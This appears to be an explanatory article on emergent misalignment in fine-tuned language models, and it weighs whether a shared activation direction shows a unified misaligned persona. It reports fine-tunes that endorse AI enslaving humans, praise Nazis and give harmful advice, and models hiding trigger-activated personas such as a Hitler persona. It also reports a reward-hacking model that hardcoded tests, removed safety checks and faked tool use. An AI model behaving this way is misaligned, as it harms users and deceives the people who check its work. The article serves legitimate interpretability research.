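# Shared activation directions as evidence for a unified persona in fine-tuned language models

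## Narrow fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour and directions in activation space

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then on examples of helpful conversation. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. For example, a firm might fine-tune a model on its own code and expect it to get better at working with that code but otherwise change little.

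That expectation fails in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data misbehaves broadly on unrelated questions. Such a model is a misaligned fine-tune. Since 2025, researchers have traced much of the effect to a few patterns in the models' internal activity, and some think these patterns represent a character.

### The insecure-code experiment

A February 2025 preprint first reported the effect, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it more fully in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code, and the reply contains only code, with a security vulnerability that no comment points out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests. It also answered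 some questions unrelated to programming by claiming that AIs should enslave humans, giving harmful or illegal advice, or praising Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

Several controls narrow down the cause. A model trained in nearly the same way on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests when a user made them openly. The most informative control keeps the insecure code but changes the request so that the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code, for example to teach a security class. Fine-tuning on that version did not produce similar misalignment, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues hypothesise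 that the intent behind the assistant's replies matters, because giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies malice that is absent when a teacher asks for it.

That control may not carry over to every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, on both datasets and sampled 400 free-form answers from each fine-tuned model. The insecure-code models gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the teaching models 4.5 to 8.0%. If implied intent drives the effect, the insecure-code models should have had the higher rates. The comparison has little power at rates this low, and Betley and colleagues report that the effect depends strongly on the model, ranging from nearly absent in weaker models to about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the later GPT-4.1. Still, the teaching control is best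 read as a finding about GPT-4o until someone shows the same contrast clearly in small models.

Datasets other than insecure code also produce emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues generated number sequences with a model instructed to be evil, removed the instruction from the data, and obtained emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on the result. Other groups obtained it from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, with rates of up to 40%. Those three advice datasets are now standard in research on the internals of misaligned fine-tunes, because they let researchers compare models trained to give quite different advice.

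### How researchers score misalignment

In the scoring method described in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a judge model (GPT-4o in the original work) reads each question with its answer and gives the answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. Answers with a coherence score below 50 are excluded from the tally, and the remaining answers count as misaligned if their alignment score is below 30. The judge is instructed to ignore whether an answer is correct when scoring coherence, so a cruel but clearly written answer can score 100 for coherence.

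The resulting percentage depends on the test as well as the model. The choice of questions makes the largest difference. The 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from eight selected questions, and Nadaf notes that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice and measured 26.8% misaligned answers on 168 prompts and 38.9% on nine. Betley and colleagues also got higher rates from their insecure-code model when they asked for answers formatted as code.

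Studies also differ in how they calculate misalignment rates. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the insecure-code recipe on a Qwen coding model. The same outputs were 6.6% misaligned when counting only coherent answers and 4.8% when counting all answers. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of at least 70, where others require 50. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) keeps roughly the original thresholds but uses a Google model as judge and excludes refusals and code from the denominator. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses 44 prompts and a deliberately stricter grader.

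So a model's rate can be compared with a control's if both were measured using the same questions, judge and denominator. A rate of 40% in one paper and 20% in another does not show that the first model is worse. Nadaf makes this an explicit rule and never compares rates from different test runs.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning works by small corrections. The training program compares the model's predicted tokens with those in the dataset and nudges the weights so that the dataset's tokens become more probable, over and over. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

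W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and only B and A change during training. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the rank r. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds about 26 million numbers. At rank 32, B and A together hold about 328,000, or 1.25% as many. The price is that the change to W can only act through 32 independent directions, however much the data might call for something more intricate.

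Whether that restriction matters depends on what one measures. In experiments, *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind when the data exceed the capacity of the added matrices. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave a network's weight matrices with very different structure.

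The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can strongly affect emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure-code data with each method and measured 3.4% misaligned answers after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave about 22%, so the effect of the method depends on the data. Nadaf studied LoRA fine-tunes, as did Haseeb and Tahir, so what they found inside those models may not hold for fully fine-tuned ones.

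### The residual stream

All of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has an activation, a list of numbers treated as a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes an update and adds it to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the updates from all earlier layers, and each update stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The model computes its next token from the stream's final state. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

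There is no reason to expect each of those 5,120 numbers to stand for one thing. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers instead look for directions, which are vectors in activation space. Each is chosen so that an activation's projection on it (how far the activation extends along it) measures how strongly the model represents something, such as a topic, a tone or a tendency to give harmful answers.

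### Finding a direction and using it

The commonest way to find one is to subtract averages. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. Two misaligned answers have the activations (5, 5) and (3, 7), and two aligned answers have (2, 1) and (0, 3). The misaligned mean is (4, 6) and the aligned mean is (1, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives a direction of length 1:

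v = (0.6, 0.8)

This is a difference-of-means direction. Projecting an activation on v means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. For example, (2, 6) projects to 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6. The misaligned mean projects to 7.2 and the aligned mean to 2.2.

Haseeb and Tahir do the same thing at full scale. They take 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and average the activations over the tokens of each answer. They then subtract one average from the other for each prompt, average the 50 differences and rescale the result to length 1. The main caveat, which they also give, is that this procedure captures every consistent difference between the two sets of answers. If the misaligned answers are also blunter or cover different subjects, the direction will reflect those differences too.

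Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, calculated by multiplying their matching coordinates, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. If a second fine-tuned model yielded the difference (4, 3), its cosine with (3, 4) would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (−4, 3) the cosine is 0, a right angle, and for (−3, −4) it is −1. Length doesn't affect the result, so (30, 40) has a cosine of 1 with (3, 4). *VIAS* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a model on several values at once, notes that different values can yield nearly the same vector, and that mixing such vectors in new proportions gives no new direction. With 5,120 dimensions, two random vectors usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3, which looks small in two dimensions, is far more than random vectors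 would produce.

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations while the model runs, since computing the direction does not show this. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, does this at one middle layer and at every token position, with a single number setting the strength and sign. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction by multiplying v by the projection and subtracting the result. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) calls this directional ablation. With the same v as before, the two interventions do the following to two activations.

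| | Activation (2, 6) | Activation (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on v | 6 | 0 |
| After steering with 5v | (5, 10), projection 11 | (7, 1), projection 5 |
| After ablation of v | (−1.6, 1.2), projection 0 | (4, −3), unchanged |

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, even one with no component along v. Ablation removes only the component an activation already has along v, so it leaves (4, −3) unchanged. Ablation does not necessarily restore normal behaviour, because it sets the projection to zero, while the aligned answers in the example had an average projection of 2.2. Both operations can also be applied to a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. The rank of a subspace is the number of independent directions in it.

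Unlike a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder finds directions from the activations alone, without anyone deciding in advance which answers to contrast. It is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large learned set. For instance, the activation (3, 4) takes two features if the set contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), but just one, at strength 5, if it also contains (0.6, 0.8). Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o. They compared average feature activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, selected the thousand features whose activity had risen most, and steered with each to see which changed the rate of misaligned answers. They then interpreted the features that changed this rate by reading the texts on which each was most active, and some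 of the features seemed to represent a kind of character.

Other work suggests that models fine-tuned on different bad data may share a direction. If one direction underlies misbehaviour in many settings, fine-tuning may have given the model a unified character, a single internal state that sets its behaviour across all of them. But the model could instead have learned several separate policies, each with its own conditions, that use the same internal machinery to produce their outputs.

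## Unified character and separate policies as rival explanations

Let u(x) be the projection of a model's activation onto the shared direction when the model reads a prompt x. In a misaligned fine-tuned model, u(x) is high on many prompts where it was low before fine-tuning, and the model tends to misbehave when u(x) is high. Both explanations start from this observation but disagree about what raises u(x).

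If z is the single internal state that makes up a unified character, then

u(x) = g(z)

for every prompt x, whatever its topic, and changing z changes the model's behaviour in every context. The word "state" needs some care, because a transformer computes its activations afresh for each text and carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Only the weights persist. So the claim is that fine-tuning changed the weights in a way that raises u on every topic at once, and that undoing this one change would lower u on every topic at once.

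A conditional policy is a learned rule that produces a behaviour only when certain features of the context are present. A model might have one such rule for medical questions, another for questions about money and another for code. Separate policies have a shared implementation when they use the same internal direction or components to produce their outputs. With three policies,

u(x) = w₁d₁(x) + w₂d₂(x) + w₃d₃(x)

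where each detector d equals 1 if the prompt has the features its rule requires and 0 otherwise, and each w sets how strongly that detector raises u. Training can change one w and leave the others alone.

Which explanation is correct matters to a developer trying to repair a misaligned fine-tune. Suppose the developer retrains the model on good medical advice and its medical answers become safe. If the model had a unified character, its answers about money have probably improved too. If it had separate policies, those answers may be as bad as before, and the developer has to test and repair each area. A unified character should appear in every unfamiliar context, whereas separate policies should leave gaps wherever no detector is active.

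### From a shared direction to one character

The argument from a shared direction to a unified character has four premises:

1. The direction represents a character, as opposed to a topic, a tone or a single kind of act.
2. Different fine-tunes and different contexts use the same direction.
3. The direction causes the misbehaviour.
4. If one representation of a character causes the misbehaviour everywhere, the model has one character.

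It follows that fine-tuning gave the model a unified character.

Much of the support for the first three premises comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found a feature they call "toxic persona" that was active in every misaligned fine-tune they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tunes' activations suppressed such answers. It was the most effective of ten features they selected for their control over misalignment. They claim that such features control the behaviour, and the fourth premise goes well beyond that.

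The second premise conflates a claim about several models with a claim about one. If a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and another fine-tuned on risky financial advice use the same direction, this may only show that the original model they both started from already had a direction that suited both kinds of training. The conclusion is about a single fine-tuned model in many contexts, so it needs evidence that this one model uses the direction when it answers questions about medicine, money and code.

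"Causes" in the third premise is also ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intervention can be sufficient to change a behaviour without being necessary for it. If adding a direction makes a model misbehave, the direction can be used to control that behaviour, but misbehaviour without the intervention might still arise another way. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. Much of the problem comes from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many readers take as causal.

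Shared implementation directly challenges the fourth premise because it allows the first three premises to be true and the conclusion false, as a very small model can show.

### Two models with identical test results

Suppose a model answers harmfully whenever one coordinate of its activation, u, exceeds 2. Before fine-tuning, u is 0 on every prompt. Fine-tuning then produces one of two models. In model A, a single latent variable z, which the model computes internally and nobody observes directly, sets u to 4 in medical, money and code contexts. In model B, each of those contexts has its own detector that sets u to 4. Both models now answer harmfully in all three contexts.

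To look for the direction, a researcher takes the difference of means, subtracting the original model's average activation on medical prompts from the fine-tuned model's average on the same prompts. The difference is 4 − 0 = 4 along u. Money and code prompts give the same result, so the directions from the three contexts have a cosine similarity of 1 in both model A and model B.

Ablation sets u to 0, which is below the threshold, and both models become safe. Steering by −3 lowers u from 4 to 1 and also makes both safe. Steering by −1 lowers u only to 3, and both remain harmful. The two models must give matching results because the rest of the network responds only to u, and u has the same value in both models on every prompt tested. More prompts from the same three contexts would not distinguish them.

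Steering the original model would not distinguish the two explanations either. Adding 4 to its u makes it answer harmfully on every topic, including travel, which played no part in the fine-tuning. This shows only that the later layers respond to u on every topic, not that fine-tuning raises u on every topic, because steering sets u directly.

Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Models A and B form an equivalence class because difference of means, ablation and steering in the three trained contexts cannot tell them apart.

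The direction itself can be uncertain too. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call two steering vectors observationally equivalent if adding either one, at any strength and on any prompt, gives the same output. For small changes, adding αv to an activation shifts the output by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each coordinate. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

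J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. Behaviour alone cannot then show which of the two the model uses.

How much this result matters depends on whether real models have such a v₀ across the relevant prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two small models and five traits, such as politeness, by adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector. The average differences in behaviour were negligible. But a random vector often has little effect on a model anyway, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the toy example, the researcher has found exactly the right direction and still cannot tell model A from model B, so that example doesn't depend on the result.

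### New contexts and retraining

The two models respond differently to a question about travel. Model A's latent variable controls behaviour in every context, so it writes u = 4 here too, and the answer is harmful. Model B has no travel detector, so u stays at 0 and the answer is safe.

Emergent misalignment appears in new contexts, and it is the best reason to take the idea of a unified character seriously. A detector that responds only to code could not explain it, because the detector should be inactive on questions unrelated to programming.

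But real detectors need not match human categories. Training on code might produce a detector that responds to any request for help, including requests about travel. The broader its detectors are, the more model B resembles model A, and a detector that is active on every prompt is equivalent to z. Misbehaviour in a new context therefore supports a unified character only to the extent that the context differs from the training data. Good behaviour in a new context is evidence against a unified character in the strict sense defined above.

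Retraining both models on good medical advice can also distinguish them. In model A, this may set z to 0, which makes the model safe in every context. In model B, it may switch off only the medical detector, which leaves money and code at u = 4.

But retraining can also change what comes after u. If it raises the shared threshold from 2 to 5, u = 4 no longer produces harmful answers, and both models become safe in every domain. So a repair that spreads from medicine to money and code does not prove that the model had a unified character. Measuring u after retraining would help distinguish the two cases, because u falls to 0 if retraining removes z and stays at 4 if it moves the threshold.

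A repair that fails to spread to other domains doesn't settle which explanation is right either. Retraining could leave z in place and add a new conditional policy that subtracts 4 from u on medical prompts. Model A would then be safe on medicine and harmful on money and code, like model B without its medical detector.

| Test | Model A (one latent variable) | Model B (three detectors) |
|---|---|---|
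| Difference of means in each trained context | 4 along u | 4 along u |
| Ablation of u | Safe | Safe |
| Steering by −3 | u = 1, safe | u = 1, safe |
| Question about travel | u = 4, harmful | u = 0, safe |
| Retraining removes the cause of u in medical contexts | All contexts safe | Money and code still harmful |
| Retraining raises the threshold to 5 | All contexts safe, u still 4 | All trained contexts safe, u still 4 |
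| Retraining adds a rule that lowers u on medical prompts | Money and code still harmful | Money and code still harmful |

A more direct approach is to examine the components that write u. Ablating whatever computes z would make model A safe in all three contexts, whereas in model B a researcher could ablate one detector at a time. In a real network, this requires tracing contributions from many layers. A researcher who finds one component active in all three contexts still has to check that it isn't passing on the output of separate, earlier detectors.

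A defender of the fourth premise might reply that model B does have one character. Suppose u represents a villain, in the sense that it is high whenever the model reads or writes villainous dialogue. Then model B portrays the same villain in medical, money and code contexts, and one could reasonably call that a single character. This makes the fourth premise true by definition, but the conclusion loses its practical value because it no longer implies anything about travel, or about what happens to money advice when someone repairs the medical advice. To matter for safety, a unified character must also be a common cause of the model's behavior across these contexts.

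### Character as a hidden variable

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state the unified view most clearly, in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They describe character as a latent control variable that a model acquires in fine-tuning and that governs its responses across tasks, domains and prompts. They distinguish character, the lasting internal disposition, from persona, its outward expression, which the context can activate or suppress. A model may therefore have a misaligned character and still behave well on most prompts.

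Su and colleagues derive three predictions from this. Fine-tuning that explicitly shapes character should cause stronger and more transferable misalignment than fine-tuning on mere errors. A trigger should be able to activate a character that otherwise stays dormant. And prompts that fit a model's acquired character should be especially effective at getting the model to help with harmful requests.

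To test the first prediction, Su and colleagues had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in character as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the answers. The evil data made the models markedly misaligned but hardly changed their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Incorrect advice without an explicit character lowered the MMLU scores but caused almost no misalignment on their measure, which counts only clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They conclude that misalignment comes from a shift in disposition rather than corrupted knowledge.

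That conclusion is reasonable for Su and colleagues' evil models, but it doesn't favour one latent variable over several policies. Overtly malicious answers train malice directly, so they should have the larger effect under either explanation. The traits also carried over between the three domains, as we would expect from a unified character. But all three domains consist of everyday requests for advice, so one broad detector could cover them. Successful attacks and trait expression were both associated with higher projections onto an activation direction for evil, but this is limited support because the evidence is correlational, as Su and colleagues themselves say.

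Distinguishing character from persona also makes the unified-character hypothesis hard to refute from behaviour alone, because if a character can lie dormant, good behaviour in some contexts is compatible with it. Testing the hypothesis requires a way to detect the character while the persona is inactive. In the triggered models, the projection on the evil direction stayed near its baseline until the trigger appeared. Whatever persisted between triggers was therefore in the weights, and that direction did not reveal it.

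### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes a more flexible proposal. A language model trained on human writing learns to imitate many characters, because predicting what a person will write next requires some model of that person. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users. The Assistant's traits explain much of what the AI system does.

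Formally, the persona selection model treats training as evidence about what the Assistant is like. The language model starts with a probability distribution over hypotheses about the Assistant. Each training example raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and lowers the weight of those that predicted something else.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how inference about a single character could produce emergent misalignment. The initial odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a careful Assistant over a malicious one. A malicious Assistant leaves an unmentioned vulnerability in 90% of its code and a careful one in 10%, so each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 9. After three examples, the odds are 729 to 99 in favour of malice, a probability of about 88%. If the user asks for vulnerable code, however, both kinds of Assistant supply it, so the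 example doesn't change the odds. This fits the result of the teaching control in GPT-4o.

The prompt is evidence too. Suppose a certain kind of prompt is twenty times as likely in a conversation with a careful Assistant as with a malicious one. Seeing that prompt shifts the odds of malice from 729 to 99 to 729 to 1,980, and the probability of malice falls to about 27%. The same fine-tuned model can thus behave very differently in two contexts.

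For this reason the persona selection model does not support the fourth premise. Its formal statement disclaims the idea that the Assistant is one coherent persona across contexts. Training produces a distribution over personas, which information in the conversation narrows further. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, add that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting persona will be. Some of their misaligned fine-tunes gave harmful answers but, when asked which description fitted them, always chose that of an aligned AI.

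Marks and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is likely to work through personas because training tends to reuse mechanisms that a network already has, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. Imitating characters is one such mechanism, and a powerful one, so adjusting it is probably easier than building something new. This argument is plausible, but it equally supports the view that separate policies share an implementation. If the machinery for writing villainous text already exists, training can attach three separate policies to it as easily as one.

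They also caution that representations a model keeps from its early training, such as persona features, may be easier to interpret than those it acquires later. Researchers would then find persona features more often than other mechanisms because persona features are easier to find, and the first premise would seem better supported than it is.

### An objection to talk of personas

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data, and that the language of character misdescribes it. They reason that if fine-tuning had switched a model to a general evil persona, the model should behave like one simply told to be evil. So they compared misaligned fine-tuned models with models given either an evil system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) or eight examples of evil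 answers in the prompt. The fine-tuned models misbehaved less on questions further from their training data, while the prompted models showed no such consistent pattern. They also dispute the second premise, because models trained on data in different formats often yielded quite different directions.

The comparison counts against a strictly unified character, for which u would be equally high on every topic. It is less of a problem for the persona selection model, under which context should matter. It also does not show that instructions and fine-tuning produce different characters, because the same character could spread differently in the two cases. An evil system prompt applies to the whole conversation, whereas fine-tuning data contains the behaviour in one kind of conversation and does not specify where else it applies.

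The objection doesn't establish separate policies either. Misbehaviour that fades gradually with distance could come from a single learned tendency with soft edges:

u(x) = z · s(x)

where s(x) falls from 1 towards 0 as prompts become less like the training data. With z = 4 and a threshold of 2, the model misbehaves wherever s(x) is above 0.5. Setting z to 0 would still make it safe everywhere, so there is a common cause, and yet the behaviour depends on the context. Neither model A nor model B works this way.

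### A whole character behind a condition

The function s(x) can also be a sharp gate that equals 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The model may then have a character that affects every topic, but only when the cue is present. Such a model would look entirely safe on ordinary prompts and like model A on prompts with the cue.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, argue that fine-tuned models can have "conditional personas". In their account, fine-tuning lowers the training error both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by tying other tendencies to features of the training context, such as code templates. When these cues are present, the model gives harmful advice and endorses extreme views, even on topics unrelated to the training task.

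One GPT-4.1 fine-tune has a hidden Hitler persona. Its training data contained about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions carried an unusual formatting instruction. On ordinary prompts, the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. With the formatting instruction, it gave Hitler as its name 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned. The instruction therefore affected behaviour well beyond the biographical questions, but the persona was far from constant even when the instruction was present.

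Su and colleagues' triggered models fit the same description, and Marks and colleagues allow for something similar in what they call the router view. On that view, training after the first phase builds a simple mechanism that selects which persona to enact, perhaps by pattern-matching. This router is a conditional policy that selects a whole character.

A model can therefore satisfy both definitions, with a conditional policy across all prompts and a unified character among the prompts that trigger misalignment. This complicates the retraining test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of benign conversation. Its misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as code, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. Benign retraining may have stopped ordinary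 prompts from triggering the misaligned character while leaving some of that character intact.

To test whether a gated model has one character or several policies behind the gate, a researcher has to include the cue in every prompt. The researcher retrains the model on good medical answers to prompts with the cue, then measures both u and the model's answers on money and code prompts that also contain it.

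## What makes an internal feature a persona

The first premise is that the shared direction represents a character. The main evidence for this is feature 10 in GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". They based the label on the texts that activate the feature and on how steering with it changes a model's answers, and both can mislead. Villains tend to be rude, appear in fiction and talk about violence, so a feature for rudeness, fiction or violence would be active on many of the same texts as a feature for villains.

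### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They expected the concepts that shape generalisation to form during pretraining. The autoencoder describes each token's activation with 64 of its 2.1 million features. They then applied the autoencoder, without further training, to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. A concept that fine-tuning created from nothing would have no feature of its own, so the method mostly finds concepts that GPT-4o could already represent.

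Researchers ranked the features by their average increase in activation on the 44 test questions across nine misaligned fine-tuned models. Eight of these models were trained on obviously wrong advice, each in a different field such as health, law or car maintenance, and one was trained on insecure code. Feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase.

They first steered with each of the top thousand features at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. They then ran a finer test on the 40 that produced the most misalignment, using strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. They set each feature to the highest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, then selected the ten with the strongest effect. None of the nine features that had risen more than feature 10 made the final ten, so a large rise is a poor sign of a large effect.

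### Evidence for a toxic character

The web texts that activate feature 10 most strongly usually quote morally dubious people. In one, two wartime airmen joke about firing on mansions. In chat logs, the feature is most active on passages that users called offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules.

Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without scruples, while others present a harmful request as historical research or fiction. To test whether the character mattered, Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary requests, and had another model pick out the jailbreaks that describe a transgressive character. Feature 10 is more active on a randomly chosen character jailbreak than on a randomly chosen ordinary request 96% of the time, and more active than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of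 the time. The second comparison is the best evidence that the feature represents more than harmful content, because the other jailbreaks also try to get harmful answers. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to prompts that ask for harmless characters, such as a cheerful pirate. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the feature represents detailed talk of breaking rules.

Steering also supports the label. When feature 10 is added, the original GPT-4o answers like a comically evil character. Asked to design a religion, it proposed ritual sacrifice and control over people from childhood. However, the output words that the feature's direction promotes most are about killing, attacks and executions, which would also fit a feature for violent subject matter.

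Adding feature 10 to the original model made the answers in every dataset of incorrect advice more probable and those in almost every dataset of correct advice less probable. The incorrect datasets include subtly wrong answers full of technical detail. A feature for rude or violent language should not make such text more likely, but a feature for someone who means harm might. The result also explains why training would raise the feature, because doing so reduces the training error even if nothing else in the model changes.

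Across the advice and code datasets, the feature's average rise was also higher in every misaligned fine-tune than in any model that stayed aligned. Some of this separation is expected, because Wang and colleagues chose features that had risen in nine of those misaligned models. They also found that their top features separated the models better on the misalignment questions than on ordinary instructions. The rise therefore probably depends on context, since the choice of prompts should matter less if fine-tuning raised these features equally everywhere.

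When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code, mathematics or general answers, some of the resulting models became incoherent and also scored as misaligned. One advised a user with a troublesome neighbour to urinate on their own lawn each morning "to assert dominance". Feature 10 was not very active in these models, so it represents something more specific than a general breakdown of good behaviour.

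OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice, this reasoning sometimes named a character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. This also supports the general idea that models adopt characters, but it is weak evidence about feature 10, because Wang and colleagues found that feature in a different model, GPT-4o.

### Sarcasm, fiction and different kinds of misbehaviour

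The other nine features weaken the case for a single toxic character. Six concern sarcasm or something close to it: sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, descriptions of what not to do, understatement and scathing reviews. The remaining three concern conflict in fiction, miscellaneous narration and first-person narrative. Wang and colleagues call the three most directly sarcastic features "sarcastic personas" because, in chat logs, they are most active when a user tells the model to be sarcastic. The label is reasonable for those three, but it is hard to see what character a feature for first-person narrative could represent.

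The features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues tested steered models on a wider set of prompts, sorted by type of harm, to give each feature a misalignment profile. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while the satire feature did produce factual errors. These results fit poorly with the finding that the toxic persona makes wrong advice more probable, and suggest that several features contribute to what a model learns from such data.

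The misaligned fine-tuned models also have profiles, but none matches that of a single feature. Models trained on insecure code more often mention a desire for control or violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often give users harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice are more likely to recommend illegal acts or say something absurd than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

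Wang and colleagues then looked for these differences inside the models, by recording how active each of the ten features was in each fine-tune. Every kind of training data left its own activation signature:

| Training data | Features that stand out | Behaviour that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong advice | Satire, sarcasm in fiction | More absurd answers and illegal recommendations |
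| Subtly wrong advice | Understatement | Fewer absurd answers and illegal recommendations |
| Insecure code | The most distinctive mix | Desire for control, privacy violations, less misalignment overall |

The sarcasm-in-fiction feature matches behaviour most closely. Of the ten features, it has the strongest effect on absurd answers when used for steering, and it is much more active in the models that give more of them. The comparison between models used only one training run per dataset, and Wang and colleagues describe the link between features and behaviour as suggestive.

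These results are evidence against identifying the character with feature 10. They do not show that any one fine-tuned model has several characters, because a character can have more than one trait. A model with high activity on both the toxic persona and satire features might portray one sarcastic villain in every context. A model with high activity on the toxic persona and understatement features might portray a smoother villain. The signatures do suggest that different training data produce different characters, or different mixtures of tendencies, even when feature 10 is active in every model.

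### A feature that rises before behaviour changes

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, always 6,000 in total. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad if the bad data was subtly wrong health advice, and when 75% were bad if it was insecure code. In both cases, feature 10 rose substantially with only 5% bad data, or 300 examples, while measured misalignment was still zero.

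A threshold would explain this. In the earlier toy example, where the model misbehaves only if u exceeds 2, a little bad data might raise u from 0 to 1 and leave every answer safe. The 44 questions might also miss rare misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on models trained on mixtures of code, the rate of insecure code rose before the other measures did. It is hard to distinguish between these explanations using only a result of zero on one small set of questions.

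Something similar happened with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples that cheat by changing, skipping or hardcoding the answers to tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but feature 10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Outside those questions, the cheating model more often pretended to have used tools it lacked, removed safety checks to gain efficiency, and made up facts about events after its training.

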